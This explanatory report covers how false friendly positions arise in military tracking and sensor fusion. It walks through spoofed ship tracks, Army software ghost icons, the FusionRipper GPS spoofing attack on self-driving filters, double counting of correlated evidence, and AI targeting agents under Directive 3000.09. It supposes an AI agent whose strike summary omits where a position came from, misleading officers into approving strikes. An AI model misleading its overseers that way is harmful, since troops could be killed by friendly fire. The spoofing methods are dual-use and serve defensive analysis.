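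In an Iowa Public Radio interview (2021), the host described phony signals from nearly a hundred ships, but Bergman had confirmed only 15 as false. Most of the rest were probably false too. If the 15 were a fair sample, the fact that all of them proved false would give 95 percent confidence that more than 80 percent of the flagged vessels had false tracks. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because several of the 15 belonged to the same imaginary flotilla, so they were not independent tests.

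### Where the tracks came from

Nobody has publicly established who made the tracks or how they entered the feed. False satellite signals are an unlikely explanation, because they would normally have displaced other ships in the same harbour as well. The feed showed the American destroyer USS Ross off Sevastopol on 29 June while it was moored in Odesa, and Goward (2021), in *Who "Moved" the Position of a U.S. Navy Ship*, noted that no other vessels seemed to be affected.

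Bergman had earlier seen a more innocent case, in which the organisers of simulated sailing races fed invented positions into a public AIS site that collects data from contributors. Other data companies then passed the positions on. The tracks were recognisably false because shore antennas appeared to be receiving signals from boats hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, when such antennas usually reach about 60 miles at most. Nobody had transmitted the positions by radio, so ships at sea would not have seen these boats on their own displays.

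Bergman suspects that a similar simulator produced the warships' false tracks. Shore stations reported the false positions but satellites never did, which suggests that someone inserted them into the shore data. A station in Gdynia, Poland, reported one ship near Kiel, Germany, more than 300 miles away. But several stations reported false positions, and some were close enough to have received a real radio signal, so a single compromised station cannot explain all the false positions.

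The motive is just as uncertain. The tracks put 11 warships from NATO and allied countries in Russian waters or in disputed waters off Crimea, which could support a story of Western aggression. But other tracks put two Russian warships in Ukrainian and Polish waters, and many more crossed no border. Whoever made the tracks took care to show the ships transmitting mainly near ports and in busy waters, where warships usually transmit. That much care over almost a year makes a casual prank unlikely, but it gives little indication of the culprit's nationality, and Bergman does not name one.

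There is no public evidence that the tracks deceived a navy. On 23 June Defender did sail through the disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia said that its forces fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. RUSI's *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender* treats this as a separate incident from the false tracks. Russian warships had also been watching the group before it reached Odesa, according to USNI News' *Positions of Two NATO Ships Were Falsified*, so Russian commanders probably had better information than a public website. Bergman worries about a ship that is nearby with its AIS switched off, because a false track could show it closer to shore or manoeuvring aggressively, with no public record to contradict it.

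The tracks would also have passed the tests that Raymaker and colleagues later used to find satellite spoofing, because a plausible forgery of one ship's voyage contains no impossible movements and does not affect other ships' tracks. Bergman could expose the forgery with satellite images because they did not come from AIS.

### A cart full of phones

A map can also be wrong when every device reporting to it is real and sends accurate data. In 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert published a video of a walk through the city with a handcart containing 99 smartphones running Google Maps. The streets were nearly empty, but the map turned them from green to red, the colour for a traffic jam, because Google's software treated the slow-moving phones as people stuck in cars.

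As with the coordinates sent in Afghanistan in 2001, the data were authentic but the recipient misinterpreted them. One person pulling a cart also produced all 99 of Weckert's reports, so their number added almost nothing to the evidence for a jam.

Military trackers could produce the same error without enemy involvement. A truck carrying 20 switched-on spare trackers to a repair depot might look like a company on the move. Encryption would not prevent this. A server could catch the mistake by checking the trackers against a list of the vehicles they belong to, or by flagging any group that stays closer together than real vehicles can drive.

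### What encryption leaves open

AIS has no way to check who sent a message, and the websites that republish AIS data accept it from outside contributors. Link 16 and blue-force trackers encrypt their traffic, so an outsider without a key cannot simply add a false warship or tank to the feed. An enemy would have to get control of part of the network, such as a device, server or gateway.

A captured device is the most limited of these. It may keep reporting as a friend from wherever the enemy takes it until its owners lock it out or change the keys. It would normally control only its own icon, but it may also show the enemy everyone else's, which could be the greater danger. Armed forces do not seem to publish how quickly they notice a missing tracker and lock it out. They have to be careful, because locking out the wrong tracker removes a real friend from the map.

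A compromised server could do far more harm, because it relays reports from many units and could alter any of them. The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) runs mock attacks on military networks during exercises. Its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal year 2023, found that the outer defences of most commands worked well, but that attackers who got past them were "generally successful". DOT&E considered a persistent enemy highly likely to get in eventually. These findings cover military networks in general, and the detailed reports are classified, so they do not show that anyone altered a friendly position. In the same year, the testers found that fairly simple attacks delivered by radio caused critical disruption. They also developed ways to reproduce the effects of attacks on aircraft identification transponders during exercises.

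Gateways connect networks that use different formats or classification levels. The sailing boats entered the public ship map through this kind of connection, on websites that collected contributors' data and passed it on. A military gateway is much better guarded, but it raises a similar problem. If it translates a report into a new format, the recipient may be able to verify only that the gateway sent the report, and must rely on the gateway to identify the original source. DOT&E decided in 2023 that the Pentagon's gateways between classification levels needed closer testing. It also warned that one command's data are only as secure as the data of everyone it shares with.

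### Ghost icons without an enemy

The best-documented false positions on a military map came from the Army's own software. In spring 2014 an armoured brigade and a Marine battalion tested a new version of the Joint Battle Command-Platform, the display that soldiers used with Blue Force Tracking 2, in the deserts of Texas and New Mexico. DOT&E's *Joint Battle Command* (2015) lists what they saw:

- "ghost" icons that showed friendly units in the wrong place;
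- "racing" icons that crossed the map at up to 200 kilometres an hour, some of them representing parked headquarters;
- 930 distress calls that nobody had sent, which covered the screen with up to 50 false icons at a time;
- map grid lines up to 1,500 metres out of place.

About 2.3 percent of the position messages from headquarters showed movement, although crews switch the system off before they move a headquarters. That figure counts any speed above zero, so some of the errors are too small to matter. The testers used equipment that imitated GPS signals, which might have caused some of the wrong positions, but DOT&E treated the icons as software faults.

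The system met the Army's requirement to deliver at least 75 percent of position reports within eight seconds between moving vehicles less than five kilometres apart. It delivered 87 percent. The requirement did not cover whether the reported positions were correct.

After the Army tried to fix the racing icons, the icons lagged 30 minutes to an hour behind the real vehicles in a second exercise that autumn. Another patch, tried on one company, cut the delay to two or three minutes but slowed images and graphics. Soldiers stopped trusting the map and asked units for their positions by chat or radio. They usually noticed a ghost when the map showed a vehicle far away and they could see it beside them. A pilot or someone at a distant headquarters would not have been able to check the icon against the vehicle this way.

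DOT&E also judged the system unable to survive a cyberattack, for reasons that remain classified. The Army told C4ISRNET (2016) that it had dealt with two of the three main security weaknesses and partly fixed the third, with a full repair due by 2018. The replacement software did better in an April 2023 test. DOT&E's *Mounted Mission Command* calls it effective and survivable, but only against "nascent actors" attacking from outside. This is limited assurance, because it excludes experienced attackers and anyone already inside the network. The testers also noticed several anomalies but had collected too little data to analyse them.

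### The Army's 2025 memo

The Army's new shared platform, Next Generation Command and Control, had a worse start. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a senior Army technology official, wrote in an internal memo that the prototype should be considered "very high risk". Stone (2025) reported in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and that the system kept no log of what users did. The prototype also ran third-party applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still to be assessed. Chiulli thought an enemy could gain lasting access without anyone noticing. He also criticised "a rush to get capabilities into the system" (quoted by Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’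 cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

Anduril, which led the work, called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already addressed the concerns. Palantir, its main software partner, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but many of the flaws Chiulli listed were in other companies' applications or in how the whole system controlled access. Leonel Garciga, Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone in early October that many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and that probably one application still had vulnerabilities.

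The published parts of the memo mostly concern who could see secret data and do not show that an ordinary user could move a friendly icon. But if someone had found a way, the lack of a log would have made it hard to find out who had changed what, or which positions to restore.

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, working with Palantir, to build the shared data layer for the whole service, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026). The Army had added more safeguards by that summer. Army officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that every application now goes through code scans and risk assessments before soldiers use it, and that Army Cyber Command had tested the platform's defences over the past year. In one recent test, monitoring software detected an application behaving oddly and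 isolated it automatically.

These steps answer much of Chiulli's criticism, but the evidence for them comes mainly from the officials in charge of the programme. An Army evaluation of a test in early 2026 did not review the system's vulnerabilities or how well it would survive new threats, and left both to later events, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that soldiers at the July exercise found the live location tracking useful, but that some temporarily lost access to parts of the platform. Others were still learning to use their tablets, so they kept backup maps on whiteboards, which go out of date quickly but which an intruder cannot alter over the network.

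### Adding, deleting and moving a friend

The danger a false entry poses to friendly troops depends on what it changes. Adding a false friend mostly protects the enemy. Gunners may not fire on an enemy vehicle marked with a friendly icon, or troops may drive towards it expecting help. A false friend can also stop an air strike that real troops nearby urgently need, but it does not in itself draw fire onto them. The effect also depends on which side is using the map. The false warships near Sevastopol would be false friends on a NATO map but false enemies on a Russian one.

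Deleting a real friendly unit's track from the feed exposes that unit to its own side's weapons. The danger is greatest when the people or software choosing targets treat an empty area on the map as proof that no friendly unit is there. Near Nasiriyah in 2003, an air controller who did not know about the forward company of marines made a mistake of this kind. If commanders require positive evidence of an enemy before anyone fires, a missing track is much less likely to get friendly troops killed.

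Moving a friendly icon is usually the most dangerous change, because the real unit loses the icon's protection while the map still looks complete. Suppose a headquarters expects to see 40 vehicles on the map. If someone deletes an icon, a simple count gives 39 and reveals the loss. If someone moves an icon three kilometres east, the count is still 40. A check that blocks strikes within 700 metres of a friendly icon would then approve a strike on the vehicle's real position. It would also block a strike on any enemy beside the false icon.

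Digital signatures can prevent some of this. If each tracker signs its own report and every display checks the signature, a server between them cannot change the position undetected. It can still withhold the report or deliver it late, and a captured tracker would go on producing valid signatures. A gateway that rewrites the report would break the signature unless it also passed on the original. Trackers can number their reports and send them at regular intervals, even when a unit has not moved, so that displays can detect when one is missing.

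Precautions against false positions can also remove real friendly units from the map. If the Army isolates a suspicious application that supplies friendly positions, or locks out a tracker it wrongly believes was captured, the effect may be the same as if an enemy had deleted those units' positions. The map should therefore keep each missing unit's last trusted position, show its age and mark the surrounding area as uncertain until someone has found the unit by other means.

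## How one false input can dominate a fused estimate

Adding inertial sensors, a camera or a laser scanner to a vehicle often protects it against false satellite signals, because the other evidence of its position outweighs them. But data fusion weights each source by its assumed accuracy, so a false input can dominate the result when the other sources are weak. Adding sources also helps little if they share a fault, because the software then calculates a higher confidence for an estimate that is no more accurate.

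### The arithmetic of a Kalman filter

The standard tool for fusing positions is the Kalman filter. It keeps a running estimate of a vehicle's position and a figure for how uncertain that estimate is. At each step it predicts the new position, usually from inertial sensors, and then corrects the prediction with a measurement, such as a satellite position. In one dimension the correction is

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

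*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* the variance of the measurement. A variance is the square of the typical error, so a typical error of 2 metres gives a variance of 4. If the prediction is much less certain than the measurement, *K* is close to 1 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the measurement. If the prediction is much more certain, *K* is close to 0 and the estimate hardly moves.

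Before correcting its estimate, the filter tests for outliers. It squares the difference between measurement and prediction, divides by *P* + *R*, and rejects the measurement if the result exceeds a limit, commonly 3.84. A limit of 3.84 rejects about one genuine measurement in 20 by chance.

Suppose false signals shift a vehicle's satellite position by 3 metres, the prediction is exactly right, and *R* is 1. If *P* is 4, the test value is 9/5, or 1.8, so the false position passes. *K* is 0.8, so the estimate moves 2.4 metres away from the true position. If *P* is 0.25, the test value is 9/1.25, or 7.2, and the filter rejects the false position.

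A larger *P* lets a bigger shift from the false signal pass the test and also gives that shift more weight. With *P* at 0.25, the largest shift that can pass is about 2.2 metres, and it moves the estimate by 0.4 metres. With *P* at 4, the largest is about 4.4 metres, and it moves the estimate by 3.5 metres, eight times as far.

Accepting a false measurement also lowers the filter's calculated uncertainty. The variance of the new estimate is (1 − *K*) × *P*, which in the first case is 0.8, down from 4. Suppose a laser scanner then supplies the true position with a variance of 0.25. The true position differs from the estimate by 2.4 metres, which gives a test value of 5.76/1.05, or about 5.5, so the filter rejects it as an outlier. The outcome depends on which measurement arrives first. If the laser measurement had come first, the filter would have accepted it, *P* would have dropped to about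 0.24, and the false position would have failed the test.

Even a confident filter can accept a shift that grows slowly. Suppose *P* stays at 0.25 and the false position moves another 20 centimetres away at each measurement. The estimate follows it, so the gap between measurement and prediction never reaches a metre and the test value stays below 0.8. When the false position is 3 metres off, the estimate is about 2.2 metres off, unless another sensor has reduced the error.

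An error of a few metres seldom affects whether a friendly unit comes under fire, but the same arithmetic applies at any scale. If the typical errors were a hundred times as large, as they might be for a track built from occasional reports, the filter would accept a 300-metre shift and move the track 240 metres.

### The 2020 attack on self-driving cars

Around 2020, engineers generally believed that fusion could defeat GPS spoofing in practice. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested this belief on Apollo, a self-driving system that the Chinese company Baidu was using for a taxi service. Apollo combined satellite positions and inertial sensors with a laser scanner, whose readings it matched to a detailed map. Its positions were accurate to about 5 centimetres. Apollo's design was typical in that it used a Kalman filter, as did 14 of 18 papers on this kind of fusion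 at the main robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019.

The researchers first measured how far the worst possible false satellite positions could push the estimate sideways. They divided a four-minute recording of a drive in Sunnyvale, California, into overlapping ten-second stretches and searched each one for the false positions that caused the largest error. In 76 percent of the stretches, none could push the estimate 0.9 metres, the distance needed to put a car off a local road. In artificial data without sensor noise, the error never exceeded 8 centimetres. The laser scanner supplied five positions for every satellite position, so it usually corrected a false shift before the next one arrived.

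In 14 percent of the stretches, however, the error passed 2 metres and grew exponentially. The false satellite positions pulled the estimate so far that the laser positions began to fail the outlier test, and the filter discarded them, as it did the true laser position in the worked example. Shen and colleagues call this the "take-over effect". They linked it mainly to the filter's own uncertainty at the start and the uncertainty that the laser system reported. Both rise for ordinary reasons, such as noisy signals or a poor match with the map.

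In FusionRipper, the attack they built on this finding, the attacker first applies a small, constant false shift and waits for the car to stray within its lane, a sign that the filter is in an uncertain period. The attacker then increases the shift rapidly. In tests on six recorded drives, with up to two minutes for each attempt, FusionRipper pushed the estimate far enough to put the car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts and in the oncoming lane in at least 91.3 percent. Random false positions, which were not timed to the filter's uncertain periods, achieved this in only 3.7 percent and 0.2 percent of attempts, respectively, on the Sunnyvale recording.

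These success rates are the best case for the attacker, since the researchers chose the settings that worked best on each recording. When they chose the settings beforehand from other drives, the rates were 84.2 and 80.7 percent. They tested the attack by changing the satellite positions in recordings rather than broadcasting a false signal, which would have been illegal. They also assumed that an attacker could completely control the car's receiver and measure the car's true position to within centimetres while following it. A military vehicle that uses encrypted signals, or one that an enemy cannot observe closely, would be a much harder target.

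Five of the six recordings lacked the map that the laser system needed, so the researchers substituted perfect laser positions. This made the attack harder by removing one of the main causes of the take-over effect, but the attack still succeeded. The researchers also ran the complete Apollo software in a driving simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a traffic sign in another.

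It is less clear how far the results apply to other systems. The researchers could obtain only one filter of commercial quality, Apollo's. They also tested two research filters, but these were so inaccurate, with ordinary errors of more than a metre, that even random false positions usually defeated them. Before publication, the researchers warned 29 companies developing or testing self-driving vehicles. According to Synced (2021), 17 had started to investigate and one was working on a fix.

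Shen and colleagues considered three defences. A receiver could detect false signals, but the existing methods all had gaps. Better sensors would shorten the periods of uncertainty, but even the expensive ones on these cars were not good enough. The most practical option was to check the fused position against a camera that follows the lane markings. This check has to stay outside the filter. If the software fused the camera's position with the others, a false input could dominate that fusion too, and the filter might discard the camera's reading as an outlier.

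A separate check can show that the position is wrong without supplying the right one. A self-driving car would then have to stop, possibly in the middle of a motorway. A military vehicle has somewhat better options, because it can keep moving by using landmarks to navigate and mark its own icon as doubtful on the shared map.

### Newer attacks and defences

Shen and colleagues found no strong link between a car's movements and the take-over effect. But *The Ghost Navigator*, a paper by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues presented at a security conference in August 2025, reports that movement matters a good deal. When a car accelerates, its predicted position becomes less certain, so the filter gives satellite positions more weight. In the paper's simulations, the same false shift moved the estimate up to 31 percent further than expected when the car was turning and gaining speed. A vehicle pulling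 out of cover may therefore have a position that is easier to falsify than that of one moving slowly and steadily.

Zhang and colleagues then timed their false positions to periods of acceleration or fast cruising. On one of Baidu's recordings, they put the car off the road in 82 percent of attempts and in the oncoming lane in 73.5 percent, compared with 59.5 and 45.5 percent for FusionRipper. FusionRipper had done much better in tests by its inventors, Shen and colleagues, partly because they assumed more precise false positions. But when they tripled the errors in those positions, the attack still worked in 84.3 and 74.2 percent of attempts, so the errors do not explain the whole gap. All of these rates depend heavily on the test setup and should not serve as estimates of the danger on a real road.

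In the 2025 work, a real vehicle running version 6.0 of Apollo on a closed road steered into the kerb after the researchers inserted false positions into its data. Its top speed was only 4.5 metres a second, and again nobody broadcast a false signal. Zhang and colleagues report that Baidu kept this filter from version 2.0 of Apollo to version 10.0. The 2020 warning evidently did not lead the company to replace it, although Baidu may have added other protections.

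These car studies counted an attack as successful if it caused a large position error. Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, studied how a small error affects a drone steered by an AI model. Without an attack, the drone reached its goal in about 98 percent of simulated flights among moving obstacles. A search program then looked for the false satellite shifts that did the most harm while rarely failing the filter's outlier test. These shifts reduced the share of flights that reached the goal to 28 to 29 percent, and the drone collided with something in about 70 percent. Under simpler attacks, it reached its goal in 45 to 67 percent of flights.

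The drone's detectors mostly missed the shifts the search program found. Four detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.56 at telling attacked measurements from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although they detected some of the simpler attacks almost perfectly. Two others, which monitored the drone's estimated position and speed, raised an alarm in only 10 to 15 percent of the attacked flights.

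Panda also proves a more general result. If the drone's steering responds to small changes in its estimated position, and the steering affects how well the flight goes, then under fairly mild conditions some false shift is small enough to pass the test and still does harm. The proof covers very small shifts, which may do very little harm, but the simulations show that the harm can be severe. The search program could make many practice flights against the same unchanging AI model. An enemy without a copy of the model would find such precise shifts much harder to discover. For defenders, the size of a position error is a poor guide to its danger. A one-metre error is harmless in open sky but serious beside an obstacle, and a 300-metre error on a map matters most when someone is choosing a target nearby.

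Small drones often rely on the same kind of outlier test. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes how PX4, an open-source autopilot, ignores a measurement that fails the test and treats a long run of failures as a sign of spoofing or a broken sensor. This is a reasonable way to detect a sudden jump, but it misses a false position that keeps passing the test.

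A stricter limit would catch more false positions but would also reject more true ones. The survey *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a test in which three phones compared satellite positions with readings from their inertial sensors. All three reliably detected strong spoofing, but the warning value also rose when satellite signals were weak or reflected off buildings, as happens every day in cities.

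Some newer defences look at a longer history of measurements. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) proposes a detector that learns from clean recordings how much positions normally scatter, and looks for many small steps in one direction. This suits slow drift better than testing each measurement separately, but a patient enemy could make the steps even smaller. Zhang and colleagues also expect monitoring of a filter's internal state to work less well against gradual changes.

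Other defences use outside evidence. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes checking satellite positions with an AI model that interprets images and text, because a careful enemy can keep the false route consistent with both the vehicle's movements and the road network. Checking whether the numbers agree with each other may therefore miss the deception. An image of the surroundings is harder to reconcile with a false position, though less so in places with few distinctive features, such as open desert.

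Attackers can sometimes deceive the second sensor too. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrates attacks on laser-based positioning, which is supposed to correct false satellite positions in a self-driving car. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, concludes that fusion makes vehicles more robust when an attacker deceives only one sensor, but that attackers who adapt to the fusion can still bias its result. Armed forces should therefore keep adding sensors, but should not treat the number of sensors as a measure of safety.

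### Several reports with one cause

The Kalman formula assumes that errors in the prediction and the measurement are unrelated. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives common reasons why this assumption fails: two sources may share noise, rely on the same map, or already contain each other's measurements. A program that treats three reports from one satellite receiver as independent evidence counts the same position three times.

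*Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026) describes how estimated uncertainty shrinks faster than the evidence justifies when information from one source reaches an estimator along two paths. This makes the filter more likely to reject a correction. Suppose a filter receives ten copies of one position report, each with a variance of 1, and treats them as independent. It calculates a combined variance of 0.1. If another source with a variance of 1 then reports a position 2.2 metres away, the test value is 4.84/1.1, or 4.4, and the filter rejects the report. If the filter had counted the ten copies as one report, the test value would have been 2.4 and the new report would have passed.

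A standard formula gives the value of partly related reports. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote it for *k* sources with equal variances, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors:

equivalent number of independent sources = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

Four sources are equivalent to four independent ones if their correlation, *ρ*, is 0, and to only one if *ρ* is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, four sources are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, and ten to 1.8. However many sources the force adds, the total stays below 1/*ρ*, which is two in this case. Replacing one of the ten with a source uncorrelated with the others would add more information than another hundred of the same kind.

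Always counting related reports as one underweights the evidence when each report adds something new. For example, two drones that share a map but carry separate cameras provide more evidence than one drone. Shao and colleagues found that telling language models to always count related reports as one made some models' estimates worse.

For example, a system might fuse three reports of a truck's location, all with the same stated accuracy. Two come from the truck's own satellite receiver over different networks, and the third comes from a drone that located the truck by landmarks. If false signals have shifted the receiver's position by 300 metres, the average of the three reports is 200 metres wrong. A majority vote is worse because it discards the drone's report, leaving the full 300-metre error. Counting the receiver only once still leaves the average 150 metres wrong, but it also shows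 that two equally accurate sources, by their stated accuracy, disagree, which is a good reason to hold fire and find out which is right.

Errors shared between sources can cancel the benefit of fusing them without making the result look less accurate. *A Knowledge-Centric Communication For Autonomous Cislunar Networks* (2026) tested this with observations of a spacecraft from four ground stations. As the shared error grew, a method that assumed the observations were independent kept giving the same small uncertainty, while a method that allowed for the correlation gave a larger, more realistic one. The researchers chose the size of the shared error, so the test shows how the mistake works but does not estimate how common it is.

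Backup checks can fail together for the same reason. If two checks each miss 5 percent of errors independently, both will miss the same error only 0.25 percent of the time. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example with the same 5 percent failure rate, where correlation between two steps of a software agent raises the joint failure rate to about 1.7 percent, nearly seven times as high. An officer who approves targets using the same map as the targeting software can likewise be misled by the same map error.

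If engineers know how strongly two errors are related, they can include the relationship in the calculation. Often they do not know, and *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) argues that measuring it under realistic conditions is harder than the mathematics. A cautious method called covariance intersection works without this information. When two one-dimensional reports have equal variances, it leaves the combined variance unchanged, whereas the ordinary method would halve it. If the reports were in fact independent, covariance intersection discards some information.

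Covariance intersection prevents false confidence from counting the same information repeatedly, but it does not detect a false report. It assumes that each source's reported uncertainty is correct. A spoofed receiver may report an accuracy of a few metres when its position is two kilometres off. In one dimension, the method favours whichever report has the smaller stated variance. It therefore needs to be combined with checks that use other evidence.

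### The odds that a contact is hostile

Identity is a category, so software cannot average two identity reports as it would two positions. It can combine them with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if hostile / probability of the evidence if friendly)

Suppose a radar detects an unknown aircraft in a war where nearly everything in the air is friendly. Take starting odds of 1 to 4,000 that it is hostile, the rounded ratio of enemy missiles to friendly flights in Iraq in 2003. The aircraft does not answer an IFF query, follows a suspicious flight path and does not appear on the map of friendly positions. The multipliers below are illustrative and do not come from any real system:

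- Silence on IFF multiplies the odds by 20, as it would if every hostile aircraft stayed silent and 5 percent of friendly ones did.
- The flight path also multiplies them by 20.
- Absence from the map multiplies them by 99, as it would if 99 percent of hostile aircraft and 1 percent of friendly ones were missing from it.

The product is 39,600, which turns odds of 1 to 4,000 into 9.9 to 1. The estimated probability that the aircraft is hostile is now 91 percent, although no single sign came close to establishing this. Silence alone would have left the probability at about half a percent.

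The calculation assumes that the signs are independent. Suppose instead that an electrical failure has shut down both the transponder and the radio that reports the aircraft's position. A friendly aircraft with this failure is silent and missing from the map, just as an enemy would be. Once the software has counted the silence, the absence from the map adds almost no evidence that the aircraft is hostile. The last multiplier falls from 99 to about 1, and the odds that the aircraft is hostile become 1 to 10, a probability of 9 percent.

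The fault can change the estimate even if it accounts for only some of the silent friendly aircraft. The table assumes that the fault always removes the affected aircraft from the map, and that 1 percent of the other silent friendly aircraft are also missing from it.

| Share of silent friendly aircraft with the shared fault | Multiplier for absence from the map | Probability that the contact is hostile |
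|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 91 percent |
| 10 percent | 9 | 48 percent |
| 50 percent | 2 | 16 percent |
| All | 1 | 9 percent |

If only one silent friend in ten has the shared fault, a contact that seemed almost certain to be an enemy is about as likely to be a friend. The fault can also be in the observer's own systems, as it may have been in the USS Gettysburg's software.

The flight path may have the same cause as the other signs. A friendly aircraft with battle damage may lose electrical power and divert to the nearest runway. If the damage fully explains all three signs, only the first multiplier of 20 counts, and the probability that the aircraft is hostile falls to half a percent.

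The starting odds determine how much such a mistake matters. If half of all contacts were hostile, silence and the flight path alone would give odds of 400 to 1 that a contact was hostile, and counting its absence from the map would make little practical difference. When enemies are rare, the false multiplier from that absence can by itself move a contact from probably friendly to probably hostile.

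To correct the calculation, a force needs to know how often friendly aircraft that are silent on IFF are also missing from the map. The 1 percent rate in this example covers all friendly aircraft, not just the silent ones. Exercise logs could supply the right figure if they record both failures for the same aircraft at the same time. Separate reliability figures for the transponder and the map don't show how often the two fail together.

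Until a force has that figure, software can show each sign and what it depends on, such as a power supply, a receiver or a network. A label of only "91 percent hostile" omits the dependence, and an AI agent that reads the label in a written summary cannot undo the calculation. The software could also present both results, 91 percent if the signs are independent and 9 percent if one fault explains the two missing signals. A commander could see from the gap that the decision depends on an untested assumption.

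New evidence can help even before anyone knows whether the signs share a cause. Suppose a controller finds that a friendly aircraft was scheduled to be at that place and time, and that such a match is 50 times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. The mistaken figure of 91 percent then drops to about 17 percent, and the corrected figure of 9 percent to 0.2 percent. Repeating the IFF query would barely change either figure if the transponder has no power.

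## How an AI agent could turn a false position into a strike

An AI agent can turn a fused estimate into a written case for a strike and ask an officer to approve it. If the agent's summary leaves out where a friendly position came from, the officer may approve a strike they would have rejected after a closer look at the data.

### What agents do in American targeting

In late June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network. Its AI agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, including targets, within seconds. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Commanders are to remain in charge of every decision. The American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe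 are partners in the project.

Agent Network builds on work by Palantir, whose software also underpins the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting program. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven's models mark possible targets in live drone or satellite video with a yellow box. On one screen, a user can select a target, see which weapons are available nearby and compare them by measures such as time to strike. In 2024 the version used by Central Command drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. These sources may not provide independent evidence, because many of them could take friendly positions from the same tracking network.

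Maven may also be worse at tracking friendly forces than at finding enemies. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that developers designed Maven for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions or keeping friendly aircraft apart. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps are each building their own command systems on top of Maven or beside it. Ukraine's battle management software, Delta, already combines friend-or-foe identification with drone traffic control and video analysis. An American AI agent may have to collect the same information from several systems, and if it cannot reach one of them, a place with friendly troops may look empty.

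Agents are also spreading beyond the official programme. An intelligence security official told Defense One that many Pentagon offices are starting to use agents and that people can build their own (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026). The official, who does not work on Agent Network, said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge. The Pentagon is also planning a command for autonomous warfare. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that guidance for setting up the command came out two months after the defence secretary proposed it.

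### Where a person has to approve

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that does not require a person to approve every strike. An operator selects the targets for a semi-autonomous weapon, while an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once activated. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use.

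The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery protecting a base in automatic mode would probably be exempt. It would still need testing, but Patriot had also been tested before it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects "that commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets", which includes fratricide, though the definition doesn't name it. The directive also lists spoofing, decoys and human error among the causes of failure, so it clearly applies to an autonomous weapon that hits a friendly unit because of a false position. It calls for developers to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" and acknowledges that minimizing it would mean never firing.

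Several requirements for AI in weapons would help against false positions. The AI has to withstand spoofing, the relevant staff must be able to understand and audit its data sources, and someone must monitor the incoming data for changes that could cause failures. A weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operators intended has to stop or request more input from them. This last safeguard works only if something looks wrong, which may not happen when a false position is plausible.

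The directive is less clear on whether it covers an agent that only makes recommendations. Software for finding, tracking or ranking targets is covered when it is part of a weapon system, but autonomous systems that are not weapon systems are excluded. An agent that drafts strike requests at a headquarters might or might not count as part of a weapon system. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in saying that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI, because the directive has explicit testing rules for weapons that use AI.

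CSIS proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to command software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Read literally, this definition would exclude an agent that asks for approval. But CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include this one. The broader wording is better for preventing fratricide, because an agent's misleading summary can cause a strike even when a person makes the final decision.

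The rules may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered on 5 June 2026 that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. As of early December, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Pentagon memo from January had apparently already dropped the requirement for human judgment, though the published directive still contains it.

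A week after the White House order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the defence secretary how the update would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by AI "targeting recommendations". He also asked how the Pentagon would stop enemies from manipulating systems specifically to cause friendly fire (Gallego, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

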